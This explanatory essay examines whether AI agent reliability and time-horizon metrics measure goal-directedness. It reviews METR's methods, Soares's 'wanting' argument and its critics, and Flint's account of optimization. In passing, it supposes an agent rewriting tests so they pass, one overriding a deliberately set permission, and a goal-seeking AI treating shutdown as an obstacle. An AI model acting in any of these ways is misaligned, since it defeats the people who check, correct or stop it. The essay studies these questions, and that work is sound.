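# Do AI agent reliability and time-horizon metrics measure goal-directedness?

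## The metrics, the definition of goal-directedness and the claim that connects them

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained to predict and produce text) that runs in a loop with tools. The model proposes an action, such as opening a file or running a command. Other software carries it out and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the task ends. Agents write software, operate websites and handle customer requests. The companies that build and buy agents want to know how large a task an agent can finish and how often it will finish it, so developers and independent evaluators have developed several metrics to measure this.

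Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, recounts that philosophers and engineers have argued about goal-directedness since the 1940s, asking what a heat-seeking missile has in common with a hunting falcon. On one long-standing behavioural account, a system is directed at an outcome if it keeps reaching it despite obstacles. That sounds much like a reliable agent. If reliability and goal-directedness are the same, a company that makes its agents more reliable to please customers also makes them more goal-directed. This matters for safety because, according to Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, excessive goal-directedness is a prerequisite for an AI that uses unsafe means to reach a longer-term goal.

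### Four metrics and one coding task

The example used throughout is a task from *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. An agent has to fix a website that lets people log in with an empty password. Automatic tests then try an empty password and check that the site rejects it. The outcome is the final state of the site, regardless of whether the agent says it fixed the bug.

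*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs, and METR makes the prediction by fitting a curve to the agent's success rates on tasks of many lengths. At the 50% rate, an agent with a one-hour horizon has roughly even odds of completing a job that takes a skilled programmer an hour. The agent may finish that job in a few minutes, and the horizon doesn't measure how long it can run unattended. Repeating a task doesn't make it longer. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could share them out. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix brings up new problems that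 make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

The metric pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k independent attempts at the same task. If an agent fixes a login bug on 75% of attempts, it has a 42% chance of fixing it three times out of three (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75) and about a 6% chance of fixing it ten times out of ten. Anthropic recommends the metric for agents that deal with customers, who expect them to work every time.

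Outcome consistency is the degree to which repeated attempts at a task end the same way. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give the highest score both to an agent that fixes a bug on every attempt and to one that never fixes it, and the lowest to one that fixes it half the time. They score it this way because they want reliability measures that do not depend on raw capability. They measure robustness separately, as the share of its normal success rate that an agent keeps when a tool times out, a date format changes or somebody rewords the instructions.

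The error-recovery rate is the share of errors that an agent repairs before they cause the task to fail. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as an incorrect state that may lead to failure, and a recovery as the agent clearing that state without outside help. Suppose an agent asked to fix a login edits the wrong file, sees the tests fail, restores the file and finds the right one. That counts as one error and one recovery, even if the agent never fixes the login. The agent also doesn't have to show that it recognized the mistake. In one of the paper's examples, an agent switches back and forth between two product pages without learning anything new, then picks the right product.

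Other testers introduce the faults themselves. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) corrupts the model's output and counts a recovery only if the agent then completes the user's whole task. Two metrics that are both called "recovery rate" may therefore not be comparable.

### Convergence under perturbation

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* gives the clearest modern statement of the behavioural idea. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any of a broad set of starting configurations to a small set of target configurations, despite perturbations. One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still ends at the same number. An ordinary web server would probably crash or return a wrong answer if someone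 overwrote one of its variables. A building crew is more like the square-root program, because if someone removes a wall overnight, the crew puts it back in the morning.

Philosophers call the ingredients of goal-directedness plasticity and persistence. In Tugby's summary, a system is plastic if it reaches an outcome from different starting positions or by different routes, and persistent if it compensates for disturbances on the way. A disturbance is something that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated. Even an agent following a rigid plan could still succeed after the login page changed colour, so coping with that change does not show persistence.

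In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Lee and McShea (2020) quantify persistence and plasticity in swimming bacteria and in a person following a source of heat. They also correct for chance, because something that moves at random will sometimes move towards the goal, and those moves should not count as goal-directed.

Put together, these sources give a definition with four parts. To say that a system converges under perturbation, one has to specify:

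- a target outcome (the site refuses empty passwords and otherwise works as before);
- a range of starting points (the faulty line may sit in any of several files, in code that the agent has not met before);
- a range of perturbations (a tool times out, a colleague changes the file halfway through, the agent's own first edit breaks something);
- a success rate, compared with what a passive or random system would achieve (a site left alone stays broken, and random edits almost never mend it).

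A thermostat with a heater satisfies all four. The target is 20 degrees, the room may start cold or cool, someone may open a window, and the comparison is with an unheated room. The thermostat is therefore goal-directed by this definition, but only for temperature and only against a narrow range of disturbances, which doesn't include power cuts.

Suppose a fixed script opens a particular file, replaces line 40 and saves. If it runs on a thousand identical copies of the site, it fixes the bug every time. If someone inserts a blank line at the top of the file, it overwrites the wrong line. The script has a target and would get full marks on pass^k and outcome consistency, but it works from only one starting point and fails under any perturbation that matters. So neither metric can by itself measure convergence under perturbation when the task stays the same between attempts. Unlike the script,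 an agent can make different mistakes on each run and have to recover from them, because a model's outputs vary. Tugby's definition of persistence allows for internal disturbances of this kind, but they cover only a small part of what can go wrong.

Researchers have long disagreed about what counts as the lowest degree of goal-directedness. A ball in a bowl returns to the lowest point when nudged. Flint calls this a weak case of optimization, and a robot that carries the ball over barriers a stronger one. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, identifies goals with states that a system settles into while it is far from equilibrium, which roughly means while a flow of energy keeps it going. That excludes the ball, and *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) quotes his reason, which is that the ball does not show what people would intuitively call goal-directedness.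 This disagreement matters less for AI agents, because the comparison in the fourth part of the definition resolves most of it. The ball is itself the passive system in that comparison, so it does no better than the baseline and scores zero.

### The argument in five steps

The claim that reliability metrics already measure goal-directedness can now be set out in order.

1. Goal-directedness is convergence under perturbation.
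2. Long tasks, repeated attempts and tasks with deliberate faults contain perturbations.
3. So success on them measures goal-directedness.
4. Developers pay for success on them.
5. So commercial progress raises goal-directedness.

The premises come from different people. Heylighen holds something close to the opening definition, as did the mid-century philosophers whom Tugby discusses. Flint words it best but does not quite hold it, since he counts a tree as an optimizing system but not as a goal-directed agent. Nate Soares's 2023 essay *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* starts from the premise that long tasks are full of obstacles, and METR's description of debugging fits it. *AI Agents That Matter* treats being an agent as a matter of degree, and lists long time horizons and unexpected changes among the features of environments in which researchers call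 a system more agentic. The sources for the commercial premise are Anthropic's remark about customers and a review posted beneath Soares's essay. The review describes the investor's complaint that models do not pursue long-term goals and the safety researcher's relief about it as "the same observation".

Steps 3 and 5 are inferences that join these claims. Step 3 is the most open to objection, because a task can contain perturbations that an agent never encounters in a particular run. METR notes that agents often write code in one go where people would work by trial and error. An agent that fixes the login bug with its first patch has succeeded on an hour-long task without recovering from anything.

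Suppose two agents attempt a ten-step job that any unrepaired mistake will ruin. The careful agent makes a mistake on one step in fifteen and never repairs one. The clumsy agent makes a mistake on one step in three but repairs four out of five, which also leaves one unrepaired mistake per fifteen steps. Both agents therefore finish the job about 50% of the time. On jobs like this one, they have the same time horizon, pass^k and outcome consistency. Only their error-recovery rates differ, at 0% for the careful agent and 80% for the clumsy one.

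### The strong and the weak reading

On the strong reading of step 3, the metrics measure goal-directedness itself, so an agent whose time horizon doubles has necessarily become more goal-directed. On the weak reading, the metrics are only evidence of goal-directedness. Long or disturbed tasks often require recovery, so an agent that does well on them probably recovers well, but whether it does still needs to be checked.

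Philosophers have a similar dispute about properties such as fragility. Some say that a glass is fragile simply in the sense that it would break if struck. Others say that the fact that it would break is a sign of a property in the glass, and Tugby thinks this view is worth extending to goal-directedness. David Lewis's counterexample to the first view was a styrofoam dish that is not fragile but would break whenever struck, because a neighbour who hates the noise would come and tear it apart. Agent benchmarks can go wrong in a similar way. If the surrounding software automatically retries every failed command, the model gets past the fault without doing anything about it. Whether the agent has then recovered depends on whether that software counts as part of the agent. Anthropic, for example, tests the model and the software together as one system.

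To tell the readings apart, researchers could find agents with equal time horizons, disturb them in the same way at the same point, and compare how often they recover. In the example, the careful agent would never recover and the clumsy one would recover four times in five. If real agents differ in this way, the strong reading is false for time horizons, though it may still hold for recovery rates. Records of successful runs would also help. If most successes contain no errors, a long horizon mainly reflects the avoidance of mistakes. And if several metrics measure one property, they should rank the same agents in roughly the same order.

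Even perfect agreement would not prove the strong reading, since two different properties can rise together, but it would leave little practical reason to care about the difference. The weak reading can also fail, if horizons lengthen but recovery under disturbance does not change.

### Capability and propensity

Much of the disagreement is about the distinction between capability and propensity, not the measurements. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains the distinction informally: a capability is what a system can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do. If one agent fails to fix the login bug because it cannot find the faulty line, and another could find it but stops after a quick look and declares the job finished, a benchmark records both as failures.

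Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. On their scale, zero is what random choices would achieve and one is what the agent would achieve if it fully used its abilities, so a weak agent that does its best can score one on a task it performs badly. Under the other definition, convergence under perturbation, skill counts directly because a more skilful agent gets past more obstacles. Someone who prefers the propensity definition can accept every benchmark result and still reject the argument's first premise. They would also point out that a time horizon is meant to measure capability, since METR chooses and adjusts the supporting software before its main test to draw out what a model can do.

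The behavioural definition has difficulty with systems that fail to reach their goals. Tugby retells the example of a cat that crouches at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat catches no mouse, but nobody concludes that it had no goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the same worry about AI, that consistent failure may show a lack of ability rather than of goal-directedness. Asking what the system would have done in other circumstances does not solve the problem, because the cat would also have gone after a bowl of cream, which leaves open what it was after at the mousehole.

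Propensities also differ from capabilities in that more is not always better. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado et al., 2026) models propensities with both a lower and an upper limit, so a system can do badly by having too much of one. Persistence looks like an example. An agent with too little of it abandons the login bug after one failed test, while one with too much might override a permission that somebody set on purpose.

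Measuring goal-directedness also requires specifying which outcome the agent tends towards. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) warns that nobody can properly evaluate how robustly an agent pursues a goal without exact criteria for being directed at that goal. Benchmarks use the grader's criterion, which may not match what the agent is doing. An agent that rewrites a site's login tests until they pass, every time and despite every obstacle, converges very well on passing tests, even though the site still accepts an empty password.

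## Theory: does finishing long tasks amount to wanting an outcome?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, published *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* on 24 November 2023. He was responding to people who said that language models didn't seem to want anything, and who asked when those who had predicted goal-seeking AI would change their minds. Soares replied that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as a large and novel engineering project or a book series with a lot of foreshadowing. He thought these were more or less the same fact, so he expected both to change together. If he is right, AI systems with longer time horizons will also be more goal-directed.

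### Soares's argument

Soares says an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it causes that outcome from many starting setups and despite many obstacles, whatever goes on inside it. He illustrates this with an example he credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to talk that way if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. This definition of wanting is equivalent to convergence under perturbation, so whatever Soares establishes about wanting also holds for goal-directedness in the behavioural sense.

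His argument has five steps:

1. A long task in the real world puts many unforeseen obstacles between an agent and the outcome.
2. Nobody can write out in advance a plan that covers them all, so the agent has to deal with them as they come up.
3. An agent that headed for a different outcome after each obstacle would rarely reach the one it started towards.
4. So an agent that reliably finishes long tasks keeps returning to the same outcome despite obstacles.
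5. That is what it means to want the outcome in the behaviourist sense.

The reason for step 2 comes from an earlier comment by Soares, which a reader quoted in the discussion beneath the essay. A plan for a course of biology experiments, written before any of them are run, has to branch because each result calls for a different next experiment. With, say, three possible results each time, a plan for 20 experiments has about 3.5 billion branches, and the planner has to work out what every result would mean, including all those that never occur. It takes much less work to keep the planner involved and have it interpret only the results that come in.

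Soares also appeals to human evolution. People find new ways to pursue goals such as eating a good meal when circumstances change, for example when they have hunted a prey animal to extinction. He doubts this is an accident, because readjusting toward a target seems to be a basic part of hitting it.

He also claims that the outcome an AI wants need not be the one its developers trained it to produce, though he admits that he gives even less argument for this. For example, early humans acted as though they wanted to maximize their descendants, but humans later invented birth control. From this he infers that an AI that pursues the wrong outcome and is very good at getting past obstacles would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

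The essay is inconsistent about how strong the connection is. Its title uses the word "correlates", which fits the weak reading, but Soares later calls long-task success without more wanting a contradiction, "or at least an extreme surprise". It would be a contradiction, as in the strong reading, if a task counted as long only when an agent had to overcome many obstacles to finish it, because finishing it would then be convergence by definition. But evaluators call a task long because a skilled person needs many hours for it, and someone still has to check that such tasks are full of obstacles. Soares also adds the condition that the connection is tighter the more an AI's performance depends on making and revising long-term plans. An agent that finishes a ten-step job because it makes no mistakes does not meet that condition.

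In 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky restated the view on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, they write that building AIs able to do sufficiently impressive things "will tend to" make them want things. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* they concede that some people give up at the first difficulty, but they doubt that a mind without tenacity could match what humanity has achieved in science and engineering. This version rests on an observation about how people have solved hard problems rather than a definition, so evidence about AI agents could count against it.

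### How much recovery a success rate implies

One commenter on the essay replied that a trivial argument has only trivial consequences, then sketched a less trivial version. Here, a "wrench" is an event that defeats weaker systems but not stronger ones. If an agent succeeds on 90% of its attempts, at most 10% of those attempts can contain a wrench it can't handle.

The same reasoning gives a minimum for recovery. If wrenches turn up in a share w of attempts and the agent succeeds in a share p, it must have succeeded despite a wrench in at least w + p − 1 of all attempts. For example, if something goes wrong in 80% of attempts and the agent succeeds in half, it has overcome a wrench in at least 30% of all attempts. If something goes wrong in only 40% of attempts, the minimum is zero, and the agent may have succeeded only when nothing went wrong. A 50% time horizon therefore implies some recovery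 only on tasks where wrenches turn up more than half the time. If the tests contain wrenches, a 99% success rate implies much more recovery, which is a reason to expect reliability to be more closely linked to goal-directedness than time horizon is.

The formula also weakens Soares's inference about shutdown. If a person interrupts one attempt in a thousand, an agent can allow every interruption and still succeed on more than 99% of attempts. Concluding that it would resist requires assuming that skill at getting past accidents carries over to obstacles that people create on purpose. That may be true, but success rates on ordinary tasks don't show whether it is.

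### Christiano's objection and the replies

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the comments that Soares overstated the connection. If a model is good at answering "Which action would best achieve X?" and somebody carries out its answers, together they may well achieve X despite obstacles. To find out whether the model wants X, Christiano would ask it how to achieve Y instead. If its advice about Y is equally good, it has a general skill at working out which actions lead to which results, and no attachment to X. For example, a model that gives good advice on fixing a login might give equally good advice on breaking it.

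Christiano accepted that such a system adapts to obstacles, and said that language models with the right prompts and tools already did so in 2023. But he objected that "want" changes meaning partway through the argument. If an AI wants X only in the sense that it makes adaptable plans for X when someone asks for X, then people can change what it wants by asking for something else. Arguments that AI is dangerous usually depend on the AI having wants that people can't easily change or test for.

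He too expects more powerful systems to want things, but for a different reason. He thinks a system that earns high reward in a wide variety of training situations is likely to want reward, or something that regularly comes with it. He expects this tendency to increase with general competence and sees no special role for long tasks. If so, a time horizon would be no better evidence of goal-directedness than any other broad measure of skill.

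Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, defended Soares. He agreed that a prompted model running in a loop wants things, to a degree, and that its users can largely choose what it wants. He wrote that this would be very safe but would still count as wanting, since Soares's title refers only to wanting, not to hidden or uncontrollable wanting. He treated whether people will be able to see and control what later systems want as a separate question for afterwards.

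Ryan Greenblatt replied that a system might pursue long-term goals without the kind of wanting that matters for risk. People wrote the prompts and surrounding software for the language-model agents of 2023, understood how these kept the agents on course, and could read the agents' intermediate goals in their written reasoning. He compared the model to a short-sighted employee whose manager cares about the long run and keeps redirecting the work. He added that the comparison would fail if most of an agent's ability came from extensive reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results. Kokotajlo agreed. Applying the comparison to a current agent therefore requires knowing how its developers trained it.

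Kokotajlo has the stronger argument under the behavioural definition, because convergence under perturbation does not depend on who chose the outcome or how easily they could change it. But that makes Soares's conclusion less alarming than it sounds. In a later review, Steven Byrnes accepts that the investor's complaint and the safety researcher's relief go together, but he still sees ways to avoid the danger. For instance, an AI could want both to finish a job and to act with integrity, and put integrity first when the two conflict. Such an agent might converge strongly on fixing the login despite crashed tools and misleading error messages but, by design, stop when someone refuses it access.

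### Flint's definition

Alex Flint's 2020 essay *The ground of optimization* provides terms for stating this exactly. The *target set* is the set of configurations where a system tends to end up, and the *basin of attraction* is the much larger set of configurations from which it tends to get there. For the login task, the target set is every correctly repaired version of the site, and the basin is every combination of code, tools and work in progress from which the agent reaches one of those versions.

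The target set has to be smaller than the basin, or too many things would qualify. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but does not bring back water that has spilled, so Flint does not count it as an optimizing system.

A basin's edge can be closer than it looks, and even for five lines of arithmetic, one has to find it by calculation or trial. Flint's square-root program adjusts a guess x by small steps to reduce (x² − 2)², and he takes its basin to be every number that the computer can store. With the step size in his code, the basin is smaller than that. If someone overwrites the guess with 10, the program returns to the square root of two. If they overwrite it with 16, the next step overshoots past zero and the program settles on minus the square root of two. At 100, each step overshoots further than the last, until the numbers grow too large and the program crashes.

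A reader of Flint's essay objected that his clause about perturbations is redundant, since a disturbance that leaves a system inside its basin just gives it a new starting point. This is correct if the configuration includes everything that affects what happens next, which for an AI agent includes the record of its work so far. If a colleague edits a file halfway through a task, that record no longer matches the file. No fresh attempt begins in that state, so repeated fresh attempts would not show what the agent does in it.

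Soares said that a chess program's ability to win whatever moves its opponent makes is a kind of wanting. A commenter replied that the program does nothing if someone turns over the board, so either it does not want to win or such wanting is no guide to behaviour in the real world. Flint's terms resolve the disagreement, because the program has a wide basin with respect to its opponent's moves and none with respect to overturned boards. Neither fact shows how wide another system's basin is.

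### Which system has the goal?

Christiano's model and the person who acts on its advice together achieve X, although the model on its own may want nothing. Whether the model or the larger system wants the outcome is a question for every AI agent, because an agent is a model inside a *scaffold* (the surrounding software) and usually acts for a user.

Flint thinks that asking which part of a system does the optimizing often makes no more sense than asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. A person needs a liver to earn money, but it would be absurd to call the liver an optimizer of bank balances. He does allow for differences of degree. A robot moving a vase can cope with many changes to the vase and few to its own circuits, so it is reasonable to call the robot the optimizer. A tree does not divide into an optimizer and a thing being optimized.

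In the login task, whether the system converges on a working site depends on where one draws its boundary. The model alone takes in text and produces text. If the site changes after the model has answered, the model does nothing until another part of the system calls it again, so it does not converge on a working site by itself. The model with its scaffold can, because the scaffold runs the tests and returns the results. Adding the user widens the basin again. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time, and the user checks the site and restarts the agent from scratch after a failure, for up to three attempts in total. If the attempts are independent, the same agent leaves the site fixed 87.5% of the time.

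It also matters which part sets the target. Flint calls a system *retargetable* if a tiny change gives it a new target while leaving it just as robust. He suggests this may be close to what makes something an agent, and gives the example of a robot whose destination depends on a few memory cells. An instruction to an AI agent works much like those memory cells. Christiano, though, treats the ease of changing the target as a reason to deny that the model wants anything. The two views are compatible because they concern different systems, since a model with a fixed instruction has a target but may have none without it.

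Benchmarks fix the instruction and the scaffold before the agent starts, so any goal-directedness they measure belongs to the combination of model, scaffold and instruction. To find out how much belongs to the model, researchers have to change one part at a time, for example by giving the agent a different goal.

### Three cases that test the argument

Soares's own example of foreshadowing may be a long task without disturbances. Christiano pointed out that a writer can decide what will happen, write it down, and consult that note while writing the earlier chapters. The series may take years, but nothing changes the ending in the meantime. Another commenter accepted Soares's argument for planning tasks, where surprises come from outside, but doubted that it applies to design tasks.

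A reader of Flint's essay gave a mathematical version. One program finds the lowest point of a curve by repeatedly correcting a guess, while another finds it by algebra in one pass. Both print the same answer, but only the first would recover if someone changed an intermediate value while it ran.

This case casts doubt on the opening premise that long tasks are full of obstacles. In the formula above, w is zero, so success implies no recovery. Someone might reply that a model can encounter obstacles in thought. One commenter plausibly suggested that an AI able to design a fusion power plant would have to anticipate problems and revise its plans much as an agent would, without touching the world. But the same commenter saw that wanting in the behaviourist sense is then the wrong property to look for, because it depends on how the AI connects to the world and not on how it thinks. Someone who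 makes this reply can still hold that hard tasks require something like planning, but has to give up the claim that success at them is convergence.

In *The Road to Wanting*, on their book's website, Soares and Yudkowsky describe an experiment by the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre. A wasp brought a cricket to her burrow and left it outside while she inspected the interior. Fabre moved the cricket a short way off, and the wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. She repeated this about forty times. A wasp from a different colony pulled the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. Soares and Yudkowsky remark that the first wasp seems to follow a script, while the second seems to have an aim.

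The behavioural definition sets a slightly different boundary. The first wasp corrects for the disturbance, since she brings the cricket back to the entrance every time. She has memorised a set of rules, one for each situation, rather than a fixed sequence of movements, and such rules can converge on the same outcome. A thermostat, for example, needs only two rules to correct for disturbances such as open windows.

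This weakens Soares's second premise, that nobody can write out a sufficient plan in advance. His argument about branching plans assumes that every history needs its own response, but often many histories can share one. An agent that has edited the wrong file, for example, can restore it whatever led to the mistake, so one rule covers a huge number of branches. His argument still holds where the right response depends on what the agent has learned along the way, as in a course of experiments. An agent can therefore finish a long task by following memorised rules. By the behavioural definition it is then goal-directed, but only in the situations the rules cover. A tester who uses only familiar faults cannot tell how wide that range of situations is.

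**A planner that starts over at each step.** Suppose a simple program looks at the website, asks a model which single action would do most to fix the login, takes that action, erases the model's memory and asks again. Christiano proposed this setup in reply to the point about branching plans. He saw no important difference between asking such a question once and asking it many times as events unfold.

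The program and the model together converge on the outcome. If someone breaks the site again halfway through, the next answer starts from the broken site, just as the square-root program starts from whatever guess it finds. All five steps of Soares's argument hold for this combined system. The system's wanting the outcome doesn't imply that the model wants it, though readers may add that step to the argument themselves. Step 3 requires a stable target, and here the target stays stable because the program keeps sending the model the same question.

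Soares anticipated something like this in the comment about branching plans. He wrote that if an adviser has to see each new observation and choose each next action, calling it an adviser offers false comfort, and the adviser is what people need to align. He is right that the arrangement is no safer just because the model forgets. But there are still at least two things the model might be aiming at. One commenter imagined a six-month project in which a person rates the AI's actions every hour. Training on those ratings might produce a model that aims at a good rating for the hour, while the project as a whole still reaches its six-month goal. Aiming at the rating and aiming at the project's goal would lead to different actions only when an action that looked good to the rater was bad for the project.

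This case is also the closest to real agents, because a model in a loop generally chooses each action based on the record in its context, which includes the instruction.

### What later success at long tasks settles

Agents have become far better at long tasks since 2023. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a January forecast of the software time horizon for 2026 already looked too conservative by early March.

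In 2023, Soares could explain why models did not seem to want things by pointing out that they could not do long tasks either. Christiano already found this explanation weak, because models were handling steadily longer tasks and their lack of wants should have counted against the theory. Given this progress, the explanation no longer works. If agents that finish long tasks despite disturbances turned out not to keep pursuing an outcome under new disturbances, Soares would have been wrong.

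But success at long tasks does not by itself settle the disagreement between him and his critics, because both sides allowed for it. One commenter predicted that AIs would manage long tasks without "general, cross-situational goal-directedness", meaning goals that stay the same from one situation to another. The commenter gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 an AI could write novels that judges would prefer at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. If that happened, the commenter gave an 85% chance that an AI about as tool-like as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, could do it.

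Nobody agreed on how to measure "tool-like". One person replied that this was almost the whole disagreement, and thought that settling it would take substantial scientific progress. The commenter answered that a bet needs only judges, who could, for example, poll AI researchers on how much a system seemed to want things. The commenter also asked what Soares had observed when he concluded that the models of 2023 lacked wants, if nobody knew what wanting looked like. Christiano similarly asked for a task that an AI could not do without wanting something. Soares had given one answer earlier in the discussion, which was to train a model only on data up to and including 1990 and see whether it comes up with later ideas about what a superintelligent machine should aim for. That test would be expensive to run, and he warned that it measures the relevant ability only tangentially.

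An agent might work through obstacles to fix a login bug on Monday and, given a new instruction, do the same to translate a manual on Tuesday. It wants things in Soares's sense, since on each day it reaches an outcome despite obstacles. It also fits the commenter's prediction, because no goal carries over from one day to the next. Researchers cannot tell from its record of success, however long the tasks, whether Soares or the commenter understood it better. They would need to look for an outcome that the agent keeps pursuing when it is instructed to do something else.

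## Benchmark statistics: does a longer time horizon show recovery from error?

Soares's argument assumes that an agent can finish a long task only by getting past many setbacks. If that is right, agents with longer time horizons are recovering from more setbacks, and METR's published test results may show it. Several people have reanalysed those results to work out how agents fail as tasks get longer.

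### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the easiest, which takes a person a few seconds, is to pick from four file names the file most likely to contain a password. A medium-length task, which takes 56 minutes, is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, using only examples to work out the rules. The longest tasks take a skilled person eight hours or more.

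To measure these lengths, METR timed skilled professionals in more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. It discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less sensitive to a few very slow attempts than an ordinary average is. If a task has no successful attempt, researchers estimate its length. The measured length depends on whom METR times. On a handful of issues from one of METR's own code repositories, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict.

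Each agent attempts each task about eight times. METR marks every attempt as a success or a failure and fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results:

success rate = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the length of the task and h is the agent's time horizon. If the two are equal, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average slope at roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length, so each doubling divides the odds of success by about 1.8. An agent with a one-hour horizon would then succeed on about 77% of its attempts at 15-minute tasks, 35% at two-hour tasks and 23% at four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 12 minutes, consistent with Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons are roughly a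 fifth as long as 50% horizons.

The time-horizon calculation uses only task lengths and the outcomes of the attempts, so a run without mistakes counts the same as a run with fifty mistakes that the agent repaired. Evidence of recovery therefore has to come from the shape of the curve or from run transcripts.

The choice of tasks limits what either could show. Kwa and colleagues note that very few of their tasks penalize a single mistake, and that the environments seldom change unless the agent changes them. So agents have many chances to correct their own errors but rarely face outside disturbances.

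### What the failed runs contain

Kwa and colleagues think horizons have grown mainly because agents have become more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, reasoning logically and using tools. As evidence that agents adapt better to mistakes, they read 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model, and gave each failure a single cause.

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
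|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

Two transcripts from the same debugging task illustrate the first row. A GPT-4 model put a backslash in the wrong place, tried many times to fix the resulting error and gave up. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet added code in the wrong place and produced indentation errors and duplicate functions while trying to move it. It then rewrote the file from scratch, which worked.

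The drop from 12 in 31 to 2 in 32 is unlikely to be due to chance. But the second row, which covers agents that gave up halfway and agents that submitted work without checking it, rose from 8 to 16. Neither kind of agent recovered after going wrong. Together, the first two rows account for 20 of GPT-4's 31 failures and 18 of o1's 32, a much smaller change.

o1 also failed less often than GPT-4. On the main set of software tasks, GPT-4 failed 70% of the time and o1 46%. If the sampled failures are typical of that set, GPT-4 repeated itself or gave up in about 45% of all its attempts and o1 in about 26%, which is an improvement but much less than a sixfold one.

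Part of the difference between GPT-4 and o1 may be due to their scaffolds rather than the models. METR ran GPT-4 in a scaffold where the model proposed one command at a time. In o1's scaffold, the model proposed six candidate commands at each step, including three meant to ignore the current plan, and the scaffold ran the one the model scored highest. This second scaffold should make any model less likely to keep repeating the same action.

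A count of failures also leaves out the runs that matter most, the successful ones in which the agent made a mistake and repaired it. Kwa and colleagues did not count how many there were.

### Two agents with the same horizon

The careful and the clumsy agent from the ten-step job show why that count is necessary. Suppose an agent makes an error on a share e of its steps and repairs a share r of its errors, and any unrepaired error ruins the task. It gets through one step with probability 1 − e(1 − r), and through n steps with probability

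(1 − e(1 − r))^n

Suppose the careful agent makes an error on 1% of steps and repairs none (e = 0.01, r = 0), while the clumsy agent makes an error on 10% of steps and repairs nine out of ten errors (e = 0.10, r = 0.9). Each gets through a step 99% of the time, and since 0.99^69 is almost exactly one half, each has a 50% horizon of about 69 steps. When the clumsy agent completes a 69-step task, it has repaired about six errors on average, whereas the careful agent has repaired none.

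Suppose outside faults, such as a tool returning corrupted data, also occurred on 5% of steps, and each agent repaired them at the same rate as its own errors. The careful agent would then get through a step about 94% of the time, and its horizon would fall to about 11 steps, while the clumsy agent's would fall only to about 46. METR's tasks contain few outside faults, so they resemble the first test, in which the two agents look identical.

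Neither the length of the horizon nor its growth shows how well an agent recovers from errors. The careful agent can double its horizon to about 138 steps by halving its error rate, and the clumsy agent can do the same by raising its repair rate from 90% to 95%. Only the second change makes an agent better at returning to an outcome after something has gone wrong, and the horizon doesn't show which change occurred.

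A model with a low error rate does not always have a high repair rate, at least in simpler settings. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a comparison of three models that tried to correct their own answers. GPT-3.5 answered 66% of questions correctly at first and repaired 26.8% of its errors. The strongest model answered 94% correctly at first and repaired only 16.7% of its errors. These are old models, and the few questions that a strong model gets wrong are probably the hardest to correct, so the results do not prove that the strongest model was worse at repair.

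### Ord's half-life

In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (May 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord tried to learn more from the shape of METR's curves using survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live or machines keep working. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, which for an agent is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Ord measured these stretches by how long they would take a human.

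He proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate, as a radioactive atom does. Its success rate then halves each time the task grows by one horizon, from 50% at the horizon to 25% at twice the horizon and 6% at four times. This explains why an agent that can do a day's work may be unable to do two days' work, since a 50% chance of getting through each day gives only a 25% chance of getting through both.

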